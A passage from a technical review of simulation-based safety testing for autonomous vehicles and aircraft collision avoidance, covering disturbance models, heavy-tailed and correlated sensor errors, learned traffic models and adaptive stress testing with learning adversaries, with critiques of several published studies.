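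Under a uniform model, every failure in the range is equally likely, so the search for the most likely failure becomes falsification, the search for any failure. Corso and colleagues describe search objectives that combine a measure of danger with p(x), but a constant p(x) has no effect on the search.

If runs end at the moment of collision, the reward can still favour early or late crashes by accident. In the truck trial, the adversary's reward is the sum of the log densities of the disturbances up to the crash. With uniform errors on [−3, 3] metres, every step would add ln(1/6), or −1.79, so the earliest crash would score best. If the tester recorded the same errors in kilometres, every step would add +5.1, so the latest crash would score best. A tester could easily mistake either preference for a finding about the policy.

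*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* tests lane-keeping policies with disturbances meant to be heavy-tailed, but its description of them is inconsistent. It draws disturbances to acceleration and steering from a Pareto distribution with density β/x^(β+1) for x above 1, and varies the shape parameter β from 1 to 10. The caption to its results describes a larger β as giving a heavier tail. Under the printed density, a larger β gives a lighter tail, because the chance of exceeding t is t^(−β). The chance that a draw exceeds 2 falls from one half when β is 1 to about one in a thousand when β is 10.

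In the paper's main text, a larger β instead concentrates disturbances at the boundary. This is correct, because the draws crowd towards 1, which the experimenters scaled to the disturbance limit of 20% of full acceleration or steering. But then smaller values of β should give larger disturbances, yet the baseline policy's reward fell as β rose. Perhaps the code used 1/x, which is uniform between 0 and 1 when β is 1 and moves towards 1 as β grows. That would fit both the text and the results. This is a guess, and if it is right, the test had no heavy tail.

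According to a footnote, half of the tests used the opposite of the sampled disturbance. Read literally, this means every disturbance in a run had the same sign, so the policy faced a sustained push to one side. The test therefore provides evidence about strong and possibly persistent disturbances, but little about rare large ones.

### Errors that persist

Drawing disturbances independently at each step can make a plausible event look nearly impossible. In the left-turn test, Corso and Kochenderfer gave each medium change of speed a probability of 0.01 per step, each major change 0.001, the turn-signal and intention changes 0.001 each, and normal driving 0.976. From one starting position, the oncoming car caused a collision by accelerating at an extra 3 m/s² in each of the first two steps. Independent draws give this a probability of one in a million. But a driver who floors the accelerator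 rarely releases it after 0.18 seconds. If hard acceleration continued into the next step nine times in ten, the same event would have a probability of about one in 1,100.

The turn-signal collision starts from a different position and needs only one toggle, which has a probability of one in a thousand. A signal stays on until someone switches it off, but the adversary must choose hard acceleration again at each step. The thousandfold difference in probability between the two events therefore reflects how the testers encoded them at least as much as how drivers behave.

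For the crosswalk, Corso and Kochenderfer modelled the pedestrian's acceleration as a Gaussian process, which gives the values at any set of times a joint normal distribution. They set the covariance between the accelerations at times t and t′ to

k(t, t′) = σ² exp(−(t − t′)² / 2ℓ²), with ℓ = 0.4 seconds.

The simulation advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds, so accelerations one step apart have a correlation of 0.88. The correlation falls to 0.61 at two steps and 0.04 at one second.

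If the sensor errors in the ten-step example had the same correlations and a standard deviation of 1, their sum would have a standard deviation of 6.5 instead of 3.16, and the crash probability would rise to about one in 95. In the most likely failure, the errors would start near 1.07, peak at 1.75 in the middle and fall back to 1.07, instead of staying at 1.5. Errors in the middle have more neighbours that tend to rise with them, so raising them lowers the probability of the sequence less.

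Assuming smooth motion can also exclude some failures. If the pedestrian's acceleration is zero at the steps just before and after a given step, the model's standard deviation at that step is only 0.17 m/s². A lurch of 1 m/s² is almost six standard deviations away, so a stumble or a quick dodge will practically never appear in random draws. The sensor errors in the same test were independent from step to step, so a miscalibrated sensor, whose errors persist, looks much rarer than a pedestrian who keeps speeding up.

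In a landing example by Lipkis and Agogino, an aircraft starts off-centre by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 0.1. It then drifts sideways at each of ten steps by an independent normal amount with standard deviation 0.03, and fails if it ends more than 1 unit from the centre line. The exact failure probability is 4 × 10⁻¹³, and they note that only a sustained disturbance could cause a failure. If a single gust lasted for the whole approach, with the same standard deviation at each step, the failure probability would be about one in 640, nearly four billion times higher.

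Some methods let the density of a disturbance depend on the current state of the simulation, but assume that disturbances are otherwise independent across time. Lee and colleagues make this assumption and write the density as p(x | s). The tester can still model persistent disturbances this way, but must identify the cause of the persistence and include it in the state. For example, if the state includes a slowly changing sensor bias, or whether a driver is currently in a hurry, disturbances can be independent given the state and still strongly correlated over the run.

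Letting a disturbance change freely at each step can also create failures that no real condition would cause. Ghalan and colleagues' networks trained on mixed weather stayed within the steering tolerance on the arterial road at every constant strength of fog or night. When the strength could differ at each of 133 points along the road, the calculation found patterns that made the networks exceed the tolerance by about 20%. No weather setting in the simulator varies this way. Real fog comes in patches, but its changes in density seem unlikely to line up with a network's weaknesses.

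### A sensor requirement as a disturbance model

Warner and colleagues wrote their p for the truck from an accuracy requirement instead of from a sensor. The perceived position of the other vehicle has a normal error with mean zero, and its standard deviation grows with distance:

σ(along the road) = 1 + 0.02 × longitudinal distance

σ(across the road) = 0.2 + 0.00625 × lateral distance.

The paper gives no units, but they are presumably metres. The longitudinal error then has a standard deviation of 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 1.2 metres for one 10 metres ahead. A 3-metre error is therefore 1.5 standard deviations at the longer distance but 2.5 at the shorter one, so in likely failures the large errors will tend to come early, while the vehicle is still far away. The lateral standard deviation for a vehicle one lane over is about 0.22 metres. Placing that vehicle in the wrong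 lane, 3.5 metres off, is an error of nearly 16 standard deviations, which random draws from this model will practically never produce.

Real sensor noise is skewed, expensive to measure and specific to one hardware configuration, and the requirement avoids all three problems. The same model can serve several sensors, including ones not yet built. Warner and colleagues also claim that p is an upper bound. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement injects disturbances "no larger than" those under p, so the truck should be at least as safe with it as in the simulation. If so, their 2,000 collision-free random runs would be informative beyond the Gaussian model, but the formula alone does not establish the claim.

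A normal distribution has no largest value, so "no larger" must refer to probabilities. Engineers in satellite navigation have an exact version of this idea, called an overbound. *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025) defines the Gaussian overbound of an error distribution G as the normal distribution with mean zero and the smallest standard deviation δ for which

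Φ(x/δ) ≥ G(x) for all x < 0, and Φ(x/δ) ≤ G(x) for all x ≥ 0.

Here G(x) is the probability that the real error is at most x, and Φ is the same function for the standard normal. The normal distribution must put at least as much probability beyond every point in both tails as the real sensor's error distribution does.

A limit on the standard deviation doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a sensor is exact 99% of the time and otherwise wrong by 5 metres in either direction. Its standard deviation is 0.5 metres, half of a 1-metre limit, but it makes 5-metre errors about once in a hundred readings. A normal distribution at that limit would produce errors that large about once in 1.7 million readings. The bound is also intended to cover skewed noise, but a sensor whose median error isn't zero has no overbound of this kind, however large δ is.

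An overbound that holds at each step does not show how errors combine over a run. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025), another paper on satellite navigation, explains that its non-Gaussian overbound still holds after convolution, the operation that gives the distribution of a sum of independent errors. Engineers rely on this property to turn a requirement on position into requirements on individual range measurements. Correlated errors need separate treatment and are the subject of *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure* (2020).

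In the sensor example, suppose the requirement is a standard deviation of at most 1 metre at each step. The tester models this with independent normal errors and gets a supposed upper bound of one crash in 950,000 runs. A sensor with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres is twice as accurate as required, but if its error persists for the whole run, the car crashes about once in 740 runs, nearly 1,300 times the supposed bound. A persistent error would need a standard deviation below 0.32 metres to stay within that bound.

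The tester could fix this by adding to the requirement a limit on the average error over a run, or by including a persistent error in p. In the sensor example, the tester could also keep the errors independent and multiply their standard deviation by √T. With ten steps, this raises the standard deviation to 3.16 metres and the crash probability to one in 15, the same as for a persistent error at the 1-metre limit. However, the model would then contain many single-step errors that no compliant sensor would make.

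The bounding claim also assumes that smaller disturbances are never more dangerous than larger ones. The filter in the earlier example, which discards only large errors, breaks this assumption, and Ghalan and colleagues' calculations suggest that a steering network can break it too. Warner and colleagues are more careful about the failure patterns they extracted from the trial, and say that the accuracy of the noise model limits how far those patterns generalise. The collisions still show the truck's developers which sequences of position errors their planner can't handle, but the formula alone does not establish that every compliant sensor would be as safe as the simulated one.

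### What safety standards provide

A requirement in a safety standard would carry more authority than one written by the testers. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction, such as those caused by ordinary sensor error or fog. ISO 34502 provides a framework for evaluating automated driving through test scenarios. ISO 34503 defines a vocabulary for operating conditions, and Ghalan and colleagues used its categories of road type and geometry to choose their two roads.

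Scenarios and operating conditions help a tester decide what to disturb and over what range. Given a rule that a test must cover all foreseeable braking, for instance, a tester could decide whether p should include an 8 m/s² stop, but not how often such a stop happens or whether a driver who brakes at one step is still braking at the next. The most likely failure and the failure probability both depend on those answers. Corso and Kochenderfer chose their own probabilities and correlation length, and Warner and colleagues chose their own noise formula, without citing a standard as the source.

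## Disturbance models learned from data

A tester can estimate how often drivers brake hard by recording them instead of guessing. The method is much the same for cars, sensors and aircraft. The tester records many situations and what happened next, then chooses a form for p(x | s), the probability of a disturbance x in a state s, and fits it to the recordings. In a test run, the simulator draws a starting state, then repeatedly draws a disturbance and updates the state. The tester checks realism by comparing statistics from simulated runs with those from the recordings.

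### Models of everyday driving

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, built a model of highway traffic from naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of ordinary people on ordinary trips. The data came from two collections at the University of Michigan. In one, 108 people each drove an instrumented car for six weeks. The team kept only daylight driving on dry roads at 20 to 40 m/s, about 8,200 hours across both collections.

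One traffic model learned from driving data sorts each moment into one of six situations, such as following another car or cutting in, and divides each situation into small cells. For car-following, a cell is a combination of speed, gap and relative speed. The 33 possible actions are a lane change to either side and 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². An action's probability in a cell is the share of times drivers in that cell chose it, after smoothing. At each step, the simulator finds each vehicle's cell, draws an action from that cell's distribution and moves the vehicle.

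Small errors in these probabilities build up over a run. Yan and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance between the simulated and recorded speed distributions was 0.786. They then modeled driving as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one, and calculated its long-run distribution of speeds. They changed the counted probabilities as little as possible while making that distribution match the recordings, which reduced the distance to 0.147. This is weak evidence of realism because they had adjusted the model to match speeds. Lane changing is a better check because they didn't adjust it. Simulated vehicles changed lanes every 4.86 km, compared with a published figure of 4.45 km for real highways.

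They then tested a simple rule-based driving policy in five million runs of 400 metres each, and it crashed 276 times, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ times per run. The same policy had no crashes in five million runs in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator whose car-following rules they had calibrated on part of the same data. With 99% confidence, the crash probability in SUMO's traffic is therefore below 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ per run, one-sixtieth of the first estimate. The gap would remain with more runs, because SUMO's rules are designed for accident-free traffic and calibration only adjusts their parameters.

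The Michigan model also has gaps. No simulated driver can brake harder than 4 m/s². In cells without data, vehicles follow hand-written rules with normally distributed noise, so the model relies least on data in the rarest situations. All vehicles share one behaviour model, which Yan and colleagues list as a limitation. A driver who has just acted aggressively is no more likely than anyone else in the same cell to do so again, so the model leaves out one cause of persistent disturbances.

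### Two good fits with different tails

Failures tend to come from rare disturbances, which have the fewest recordings. Suppose a tester has recorded 200 independent errors from a distance sensor and needs the probability of an error larger than 6 metres. None of the errors is that large, so the tester has to fit a distribution and extrapolate. Two common bell-shaped distributions, a normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre and a logistic with a scale of 0.57 metres, fit the invented counts below about equally well.

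| Size of error, either direction | Recorded | Normal | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 m | 80 | 76.6 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 m | 59 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 34 | 36.7 | 32.1 |
| 1.5 to 2 m | 16 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| 2 to 3 m | 10 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Over 3 m | 1 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Probability of more than 5 m | None recorded | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 3,200 |
| Probability of more than 6 m | None recorded | 1 in 507 million | 1 in 18,600 |

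The recorded counts are only 8% more probable under the logistic distribution, which is too small a difference to justify preferring it. But under that distribution, an error of more than 6 metres is about 27,000 times as likely. If every such error causes a crash, the estimated crash rate changes by the same factor.

Without assuming a family, the tester can conclude with 99% confidence only that errors this large make up less than 2.3% of readings. About a thousand independent readings would usually be enough to tell these two families apart, because they also differ slightly in the middle, but wouldn't establish how often very large errors occur. If a sensor had normal errors in 99,999 readings out of 100,000 and a huge error in the other one, the tester would need about 460,000 independent readings for a 99% chance of seeing a huge error. Successive readings from one drive are rarely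 independent, so the tester would need more than that in practice.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, compared two families on real driving. They trained a neural network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. They then divided each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation and fitted the results with a "shifted power law", under which the probability of exceeding σ in either direction is

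(1 + σ/a)^(1/k), with a > 0 and k < 0.

Errors of more than five predicted standard deviations were on average 71,000 times as common as a normal distribution implied, while the power law came close to the observed frequency. In simulated highway traffic, human drivers whose errors followed a normal distribution had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, compared with about 70 expected at the real rate of about two per million miles. When the errors followed the power law, the rate was 3.1 crashes per million miles.

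The factor of 71,000 overstates the effect of the tail's shape. If the comparison is with a standard normal, as the paper's example suggests, about 4% of errors lay beyond five predicted standard deviations. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values beyond five of its true standard deviations, so the network was probably predicting too small a spread. In the data from Waymo's vehicles, the fitted power law has a standard deviation of about 2.1 in these units and puts 3.1% of errors beyond five units. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation would put 1.6% there, about half as many. The shape matters much more further out, and the probabilities of an error beyond 15 units differ by a factor of more than a billion.

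The agreement with real crash rates is also less certain than it appears. The reported test statistic implies that the power-law rate for human drivers is based on about four crashes in 1.3 million miles, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from roughly one to eight crashes per million miles.

The policy that Yan and colleagues tested crashed about 110 times as often as human drivers do, by the same benchmark of two crashes per million miles. The policy may have been poor, or the simulated traffic may have been too dangerous. Their checks on speeds, gaps and lane changes can't show which is true.

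### Using crash records to fix the tail

Crash records contain the rare events that ordinary driving data lack. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts from car-following and lane-changing rules calibrated on recorded driving. These rules alone don't produce realistic dangerous events, so the paper adds human errors to the simulated drivers. It sets the probabilities of these errors using five years of Michigan crash data, so that the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes match the records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes the procedure, which gives each kind of error a base probability. Each type of crash depends on several kinds of error, and an iterative search scales the probabilities until the simulated mix of crashes is as close as possible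 to the real one.

Once a model has been calibrated to crash statistics, matching those statistics is no longer evidence that it is realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) has a milder form of this problem. It reports that its generated crashes closely follow the real distribution of crash types, but its generator uses that distribution as auxiliary information. A stronger check would use data left out of the calibration, such as crashes from another state.

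Different combinations of driver errors can also produce the same mix of crashes. Suppose inattention and misjudged gaps both lead to rear-end collisions. If a policy handles one error well and the other badly, its estimated failure probability would depend on how many of those collisions were attributed to each error during calibration.

### Perception errors

Engineers can model a sensor's mistakes in a similar way. A perception error model, as *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines it, replaces the whole chain of sensors and detection software with

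PEM(W) = W + ε,

where W is the true environment and ε is the error. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) presents this as a way to make simulation more realistic at low computing cost, because nobody has to model how the detector works. To fit ε, the tester runs the detector on scenes where the true positions are known and subtracts the truth from the output. In a test run, the simulator draws an error suited to the current scene, adds it to the true state and passes the result to the planner.

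A model of missed objects has to use probabilities instead of distances. *CODEI* (2025) estimates how often a detector misses an object or reports one that isn't there, separately for each class of object, appearance and environment. It gives each rate a confidence interval and uses the upper end for a worst-case analysis. This covers uncertainty about the rate, but a rate per frame doesn't determine how long a miss lasts. At a 10% miss rate, the chance of missing an object in all ten frames of a given sequence is one in ten billion if misses are independent, but about one in 26 if each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. A tester therefore has to fit the model to sequences of frames. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a 2018 sensor model based on hidden Markov models, which can represent this kind of persistence.

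A Stanford project with advisers from the insurer Allstate put a learned error model inside adaptive stress testing. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, first ran a simulator and recorded each true state s and the error x in the perceived state. They then fitted a mixture density network, in which a neural network sets the parameters of several normal distributions according to the state:

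η(x, s) = Σₖ πₖ(s) N(x | μₖ(s), Σₖ(s)).

Here πₖ, μₖ and Σₖ are the weight, mean and covariance of the k-th normal distribution. The error can therefore be larger for a distant obstacle than for a near one. In the second phase, a tree search looks for the collision with the highest total log η. The method then adds the new states from the search to the data and repeats both phases.

To check the fit, Moss and colleagues added noise from a known distribution and compared the learned model with it. In one setting, a standard measure of the difference between distributions was 0.16 for the learned model and 21.9 for a baseline with randomly chosen parameters. But the added noise was normal and the learned model was a mixture of two normals, so the fitted family included the true distribution. The check doesn't show how the method would handle a sensor with heavy-tailed errors. This limitation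 matters more when searching for failures, because the search may settle on large errors whose density the fitted model extrapolates.

The policies under test were three driver models. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a set of rules for following the car ahead, the Princeton model also follows simple rules, and the third plans ahead by optimisation. Across six scenarios, the search caused collisions in 88% of runs with IDM, 72% with the Princeton model and 33% with the planning policy. As in the truck trial, these percentages are not crash rates on the road. The planning policy crashed less often but at more than twice the closing speed. It ranked as the safest of the three when failure measures counted ten times as much as cost measures, and as the riskiest when all measures counted equally.

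Moss and colleagues did not repeat the search with hand-set noise, so the study doesn't show how learning the noise model changed the failures. The study's noise also came from a simulator. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared simulated with real sensing and found that depth errors for obstacles in fully simulated lidar averaged 0.108 metres and reached 1.068 metres. That maximum is more than five standard deviations above the mean, another sign that a normal distribution could miss the largest errors.

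### Aircraft encounters

In aviation, an encounter model describes how aircraft behave when they come close to one another. Testers have used models based on radar data since the 1980s, when they began testing TCAS, an airborne collision avoidance system. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes newer encounter models built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

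The builders first search the tracks for encounters and extract the relevant variables. They then fit two Bayesian networks, which break a large joint distribution into smaller conditional ones that can each be estimated from less data. The first network gives the probabilities of the starting states of both aircraft, and the second gives the probabilities of the variables at the next time step, given their current values. To generate an encounter, the simulator draws a starting state from the first network and then samples each later time step from the second.

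Testers run the avoidance system on many such encounters and count near mid-air collisions. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) defines these as passes within 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically at the same time. Its test set has 1,000 encounters between aircraft flying in straight lines, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision without avoidance. Such a set is useful for comparing systems but contains no intruder that turns at the last moment. The share of failures is a probability per encounter, so converting it to a rate per flight hour requires a separate estimate of how often encounters happen.

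A tester can check the realism of such a model by holding back some of the radar tracks and comparing their turn rates and closest distances with those in generated encounters. This check can't show how pilots would respond to an avoidance system that wasn't in use when the radar data were collected. In their aviation tests, Lee and colleagues drew encounters from a model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built from national radar data. The simulated pilots followed this model only while no instruction to climb or descend was active. During an instruction, a separate model determined their response, so the radar data did not determine their behaviour in the most critical seconds.

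### One planner in different traffic

Recent work on driving simulators has measured how much the traffic model affects the results. Much of it uses nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that nuPlan's simulated vehicles either replay their recorded paths, whatever the tested planner does, or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The benchmark doesn't model pedestrians and cyclists as reactive, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

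In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM vehicles near the planner with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates trajectories by gradually removing noise. They ran the same planner with each kind of traffic in a set of difficult scenarios, for eight seconds at a time. As one check of realism, they compared the distribution of time-to-collision in simulation with that in the recordings. Time-to-collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course.

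| Traffic around the planner | Planner collisions | Mismatch in time-to-collision (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths replayed | 1.53% | — |
| IDM | 2.33% | 6.15 |
| Diffusion model without reactions | 8.92% | 6.20 |
| Nexus, an earlier reactive diffusion model | 1.75% | 1.80 |
| nuPlan-R's diffusion model | 1.45% | 1.49 |

The planner's collision rate varied sixfold depending on the traffic model. The planner had fewer collisions in the more realistic traffic than in traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is hand-written, so in this test IDM overestimated the danger.

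*AutoWorld* (2026) reports a similar spread between two learned simulators. A rule-based planner collided with other vehicles at a rate of 34.5% in Nexus traffic and 10.5% in AutoWorld traffic, and a learned planner at 38.3% and 13.1%. The paper treats its simulator's lower rates as a strength, but a tester needs to compare them with real rates before concluding that, because traffic that swerves around every mistake would also produce few collisions. Such rates also mean little outside the experiment that produced them. Nexus gave 1.75% in Peng and colleagues' test and 34.5% in this one, with different planners and set-ups.

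A larger comparison, *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025), found that hand-written traffic made planners look better than they were. It replaced IDM with SMART, a neural network trained to predict each vehicle's next movement. Over eight seconds, SMART's average error against the recorded paths was 0.75 metres, compared with 9.6 for IDM. Nearly all planners scored lower in SMART traffic, usually by two to eight points out of 100. In ten lane-change scenarios with dense traffic, two learned planners fell from 61 to 0. Another planner fell from 73, one of the highest scores in IDM traffic, to 24. The simple IDM planner fell only from 63 to 53, which was the highest score in SMART traffic.

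A planner can score lower without crashing more. On the main benchmark, the collision part of the score fell for eight planners and rose for five, while progress along the route fell for eleven of the thirteen. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Some of nuPlan's measures reward staying close to what the recorded human did, which is harder when other vehicles react and the scene develops differently. A replay of the human driver's own path scored 94 when the other vehicles also replayed theirs, but 76 in SMART traffic.

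SMART assigns probabilities to many possible movements, but Hagedorn and colleagues always selected the most probable one to make runs repeatable. Their traffic therefore never makes an unlikely move, even if the network has learned that move's probability accurately. The results show how planners handle typical reactive traffic, but they can't be used to estimate the probability of failure under the learned distribution.

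### Recorded and unrecorded events

The best argument for learning p from data is that its probabilities then estimate how often disturbances occur in real traffic. Of the two acceleration distributions in Gietelink and colleagues' cruise-control test, only the one that roughly matched field measurements can be taken as a description of traffic. Critics can also check a fitted model against new recordings. Naturalistic models are therefore a good starting point for accelerated testing, and they could also help penalise adversaries that behave unrealistically.

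The argument for learning disturbance models from data is weaker for events the recordings don't contain. The Michigan data cover no rain or night driving, and the model built from them excludes an 8 m/s² stop. A tester who writes p by hand can include that stop, but its probability is then assumed rather than measured. Most learned models also contain hand-written parts, such as the rules Yan and colleagues used in cells without data or the normal distributions in Moss and colleagues' noise model. These parts tend to matter most in the tail, so a failure probability from a learned model can depend heavily on assumptions that haven't been tested against recordings.

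Recordings of human traffic, however many, can't show how people will treat a new policy. Drivers may learn that an autonomous car always yields and start cutting in front of it. A replayed vehicle can't respond to the policy, and a vehicle controlled by a learned model responds as people did to the human drivers in its training data. Policies can also adapt to the simulated traffic. The best planner in Hagedorn and colleagues' main comparison had trained in IDM traffic, and its score in the dense lane-change scenarios fell from 66 to 29 when SMART vehicles replaced the IDM vehicles. Recordings of people around the deployed vehicle would show how they react to the policy, but these can't be collected until the policy is on the road.

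## Adversaries that learn to cause failures

A disturbance model p fitted to recorded traffic produces believable disturbances, but a mature policy may go millions of draws from it without failing. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbances. The adversary learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, which is highest when it causes failures with disturbances that have a high density under p.

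### How adaptive stress testing works

Lee and colleagues treat each simulated run as a series of choices by the adversary:

1. The adversary observes the simulator's state s, if the simulator reveals it, and picks a disturbance x.
2. The simulator advances one step, and the adversary receives log p(x | s), which is higher for more likely disturbances.
3. The run ends when the policy fails or time runs out. After a failure, the adversary receives a fixed reward R_E. Otherwise it loses the miss distance d, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft during the run.

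The total reward for a run is therefore

G = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R_E if the run fails,

G = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it does not.

All failing runs receive the same R_E, so their totals differ only in the sum of the logarithms. That sum is the logarithm of the product of the densities, and the product is p(x), the density of the whole disturbance trajectory. The failing run with the highest total is therefore the most likely failure. The miss distance doesn't affect this comparison, but it helps the adversary early in training, when no run has failed yet and the adversary has to learn which runs came close.

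Lee and colleagues end their derivation by replacing the sum of logarithms with the product of the densities, but they leave R_E and d unchanged. This doesn't affect how failing runs rank against each other, but it can change whether a failing run scores higher than a safe one, because the two parts of the reward are then on different scales.

### The size of the penalty

The highest-scoring run may not be a failure, depending on how R_E and d compare with the log densities. Suppose the sensor errors in the ten-step example are independent standard normals, and the adversary gets 1 point for a crash and otherwise loses 1 point for each metre by which the total error falls short of 15. Leaving out constants, the most likely crash has errors of about 1.5 at every step and a log density of −11.25, so it scores −10.25. Errors of 1 at every step cause no crash but score −10, so the adversary does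 better with a safe run. If the adversary lost 1 point per centimetre instead, that safe run would score −505 and the crash would score higher.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) avoids this problem with a penalty for runs without a failure, large enough that even a very unlikely failure scores higher than every safe run. Raising the penalty beyond that point does not change which single run is best, but it can change what the adversary learns, because a learning adversary usually adds some randomness to its choices and maximises its average reward.

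Suppose the adversary can choose only the mean of the ten errors, and each error varies around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The table shows its best choice, calculated directly, for each of three penalties. The last column compares the density of ten errors at the chosen mean with the density of the most likely failure.

| Penalty for not crashing | Mean error the adversary chooses | Runs that crash | Density relative to the most likely failure |
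|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 m | Almost none | Not a failure |
| 20 | 1.73 m | 93% | 42 times lower |
| 10,000 | 2.10 m | 99.99% | 45,000 times lower |

With a small penalty, the adversary does not try to cause a crash, but with a very large one it pushes the errors far past the crash threshold to ensure a crash, even though errors that large have much lower density. A tester who wants likely failures therefore needs a penalty just large enough that the adversary causes them, or has to search the sampled runs for likelier failures afterwards. Neither paper reports an experiment on the size of the penalty.

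Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer also point out that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can converge to a local optimum. They value the most likely failure partly because its likelihood is an upper bound on that of any other failure. As in the sensor example, however, its probability density does not measure the overall risk.

### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues used AST to test prototypes of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system designed to succeed TCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the adversary could not observe the full simulation. Instead, it chose random seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. Each seed makes the simulator draw a particular disturbance from p, and repeating the same seeds reproduces the same run, so the list of seeds used so far can stand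 in for the hidden state.

The adversary chose its seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the opening steps of earlier runs as branches of a tree. At each branching point, it follows the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n).

Here Q is the average reward after choosing that seed, N counts visits to the branching point, and n counts how often the search has tried the seed there. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has tried less often. The search adds new seeds to the tree as N grows. Once a run leaves the stored branches, the search completes it with random seeds.

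This search draws every disturbance from p, but it can keep a promising start and redraw what follows. In the sensor example, ten independent normal errors all exceed 1.5 about once in 560 billion runs. A search that redrew each error until it exceeded 1.5 would need about 15 draws per step, or 150 in total. A real search needs many more because it has to learn which draws are worth keeping.

In the aircraft tests, the adversary controlled the pilots' commands, except for their vertical response to an instruction. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed perfectly, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one. Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations of the search from each of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the situations. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations per situation, they found near mid-air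 collisions in 25 of 100. As in the truck trial, these are not collision rates, and the search may have missed failures in the other situations.

Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with random sampling from the encounter model, giving both the same computing time on the same laptop. Over 100 two-aircraft situations, tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit rose, while random sampling found none at any limit they tried. Random sampling can still measure the near mid-air collision rate with enough runs. In a Lincoln Laboratory evaluation that they cite, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ across about six million encounters.

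In many of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft flew in unusual ways. Some pilots manoeuvred against an instruction before obeying it. In other runs, a level aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass, too late for any instruction to help. Lee and colleagues think such cases are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator does not include.

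The three-aircraft tests exposed a weakness in the logic of ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. In rare cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then received the same climb-rate instruction, so obeying it did not separate them vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. A modified Intelligent Driver Model controlled the car and ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. At each step, the adversary set six numbers for each pedestrian: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. The disturbance model was a normal distribution with mean zero, so an undisturbed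 pedestrian kept walking at the same speed.

The study compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning. In the deep reinforcement learning method, a neural network takes observations of the simulation as input and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the adversary draws its disturbances from that distribution. A reward closer to zero means less disturbance.

| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, tree search | Reward, tree search (without sensor noise) | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, deep learning |
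|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 (−71) | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One, starting 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 (−15) | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two | 1.61 billion | −161 (−104) | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep learning needs less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. By their own figures, however, it needed 43% as many when the pedestrian started 4 metres away. They also multiplied the average number of steps in one tree search by 100, to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search found a collision with that pedestrian after about 18,500 steps on average, compared with 800,000 for deep learning.

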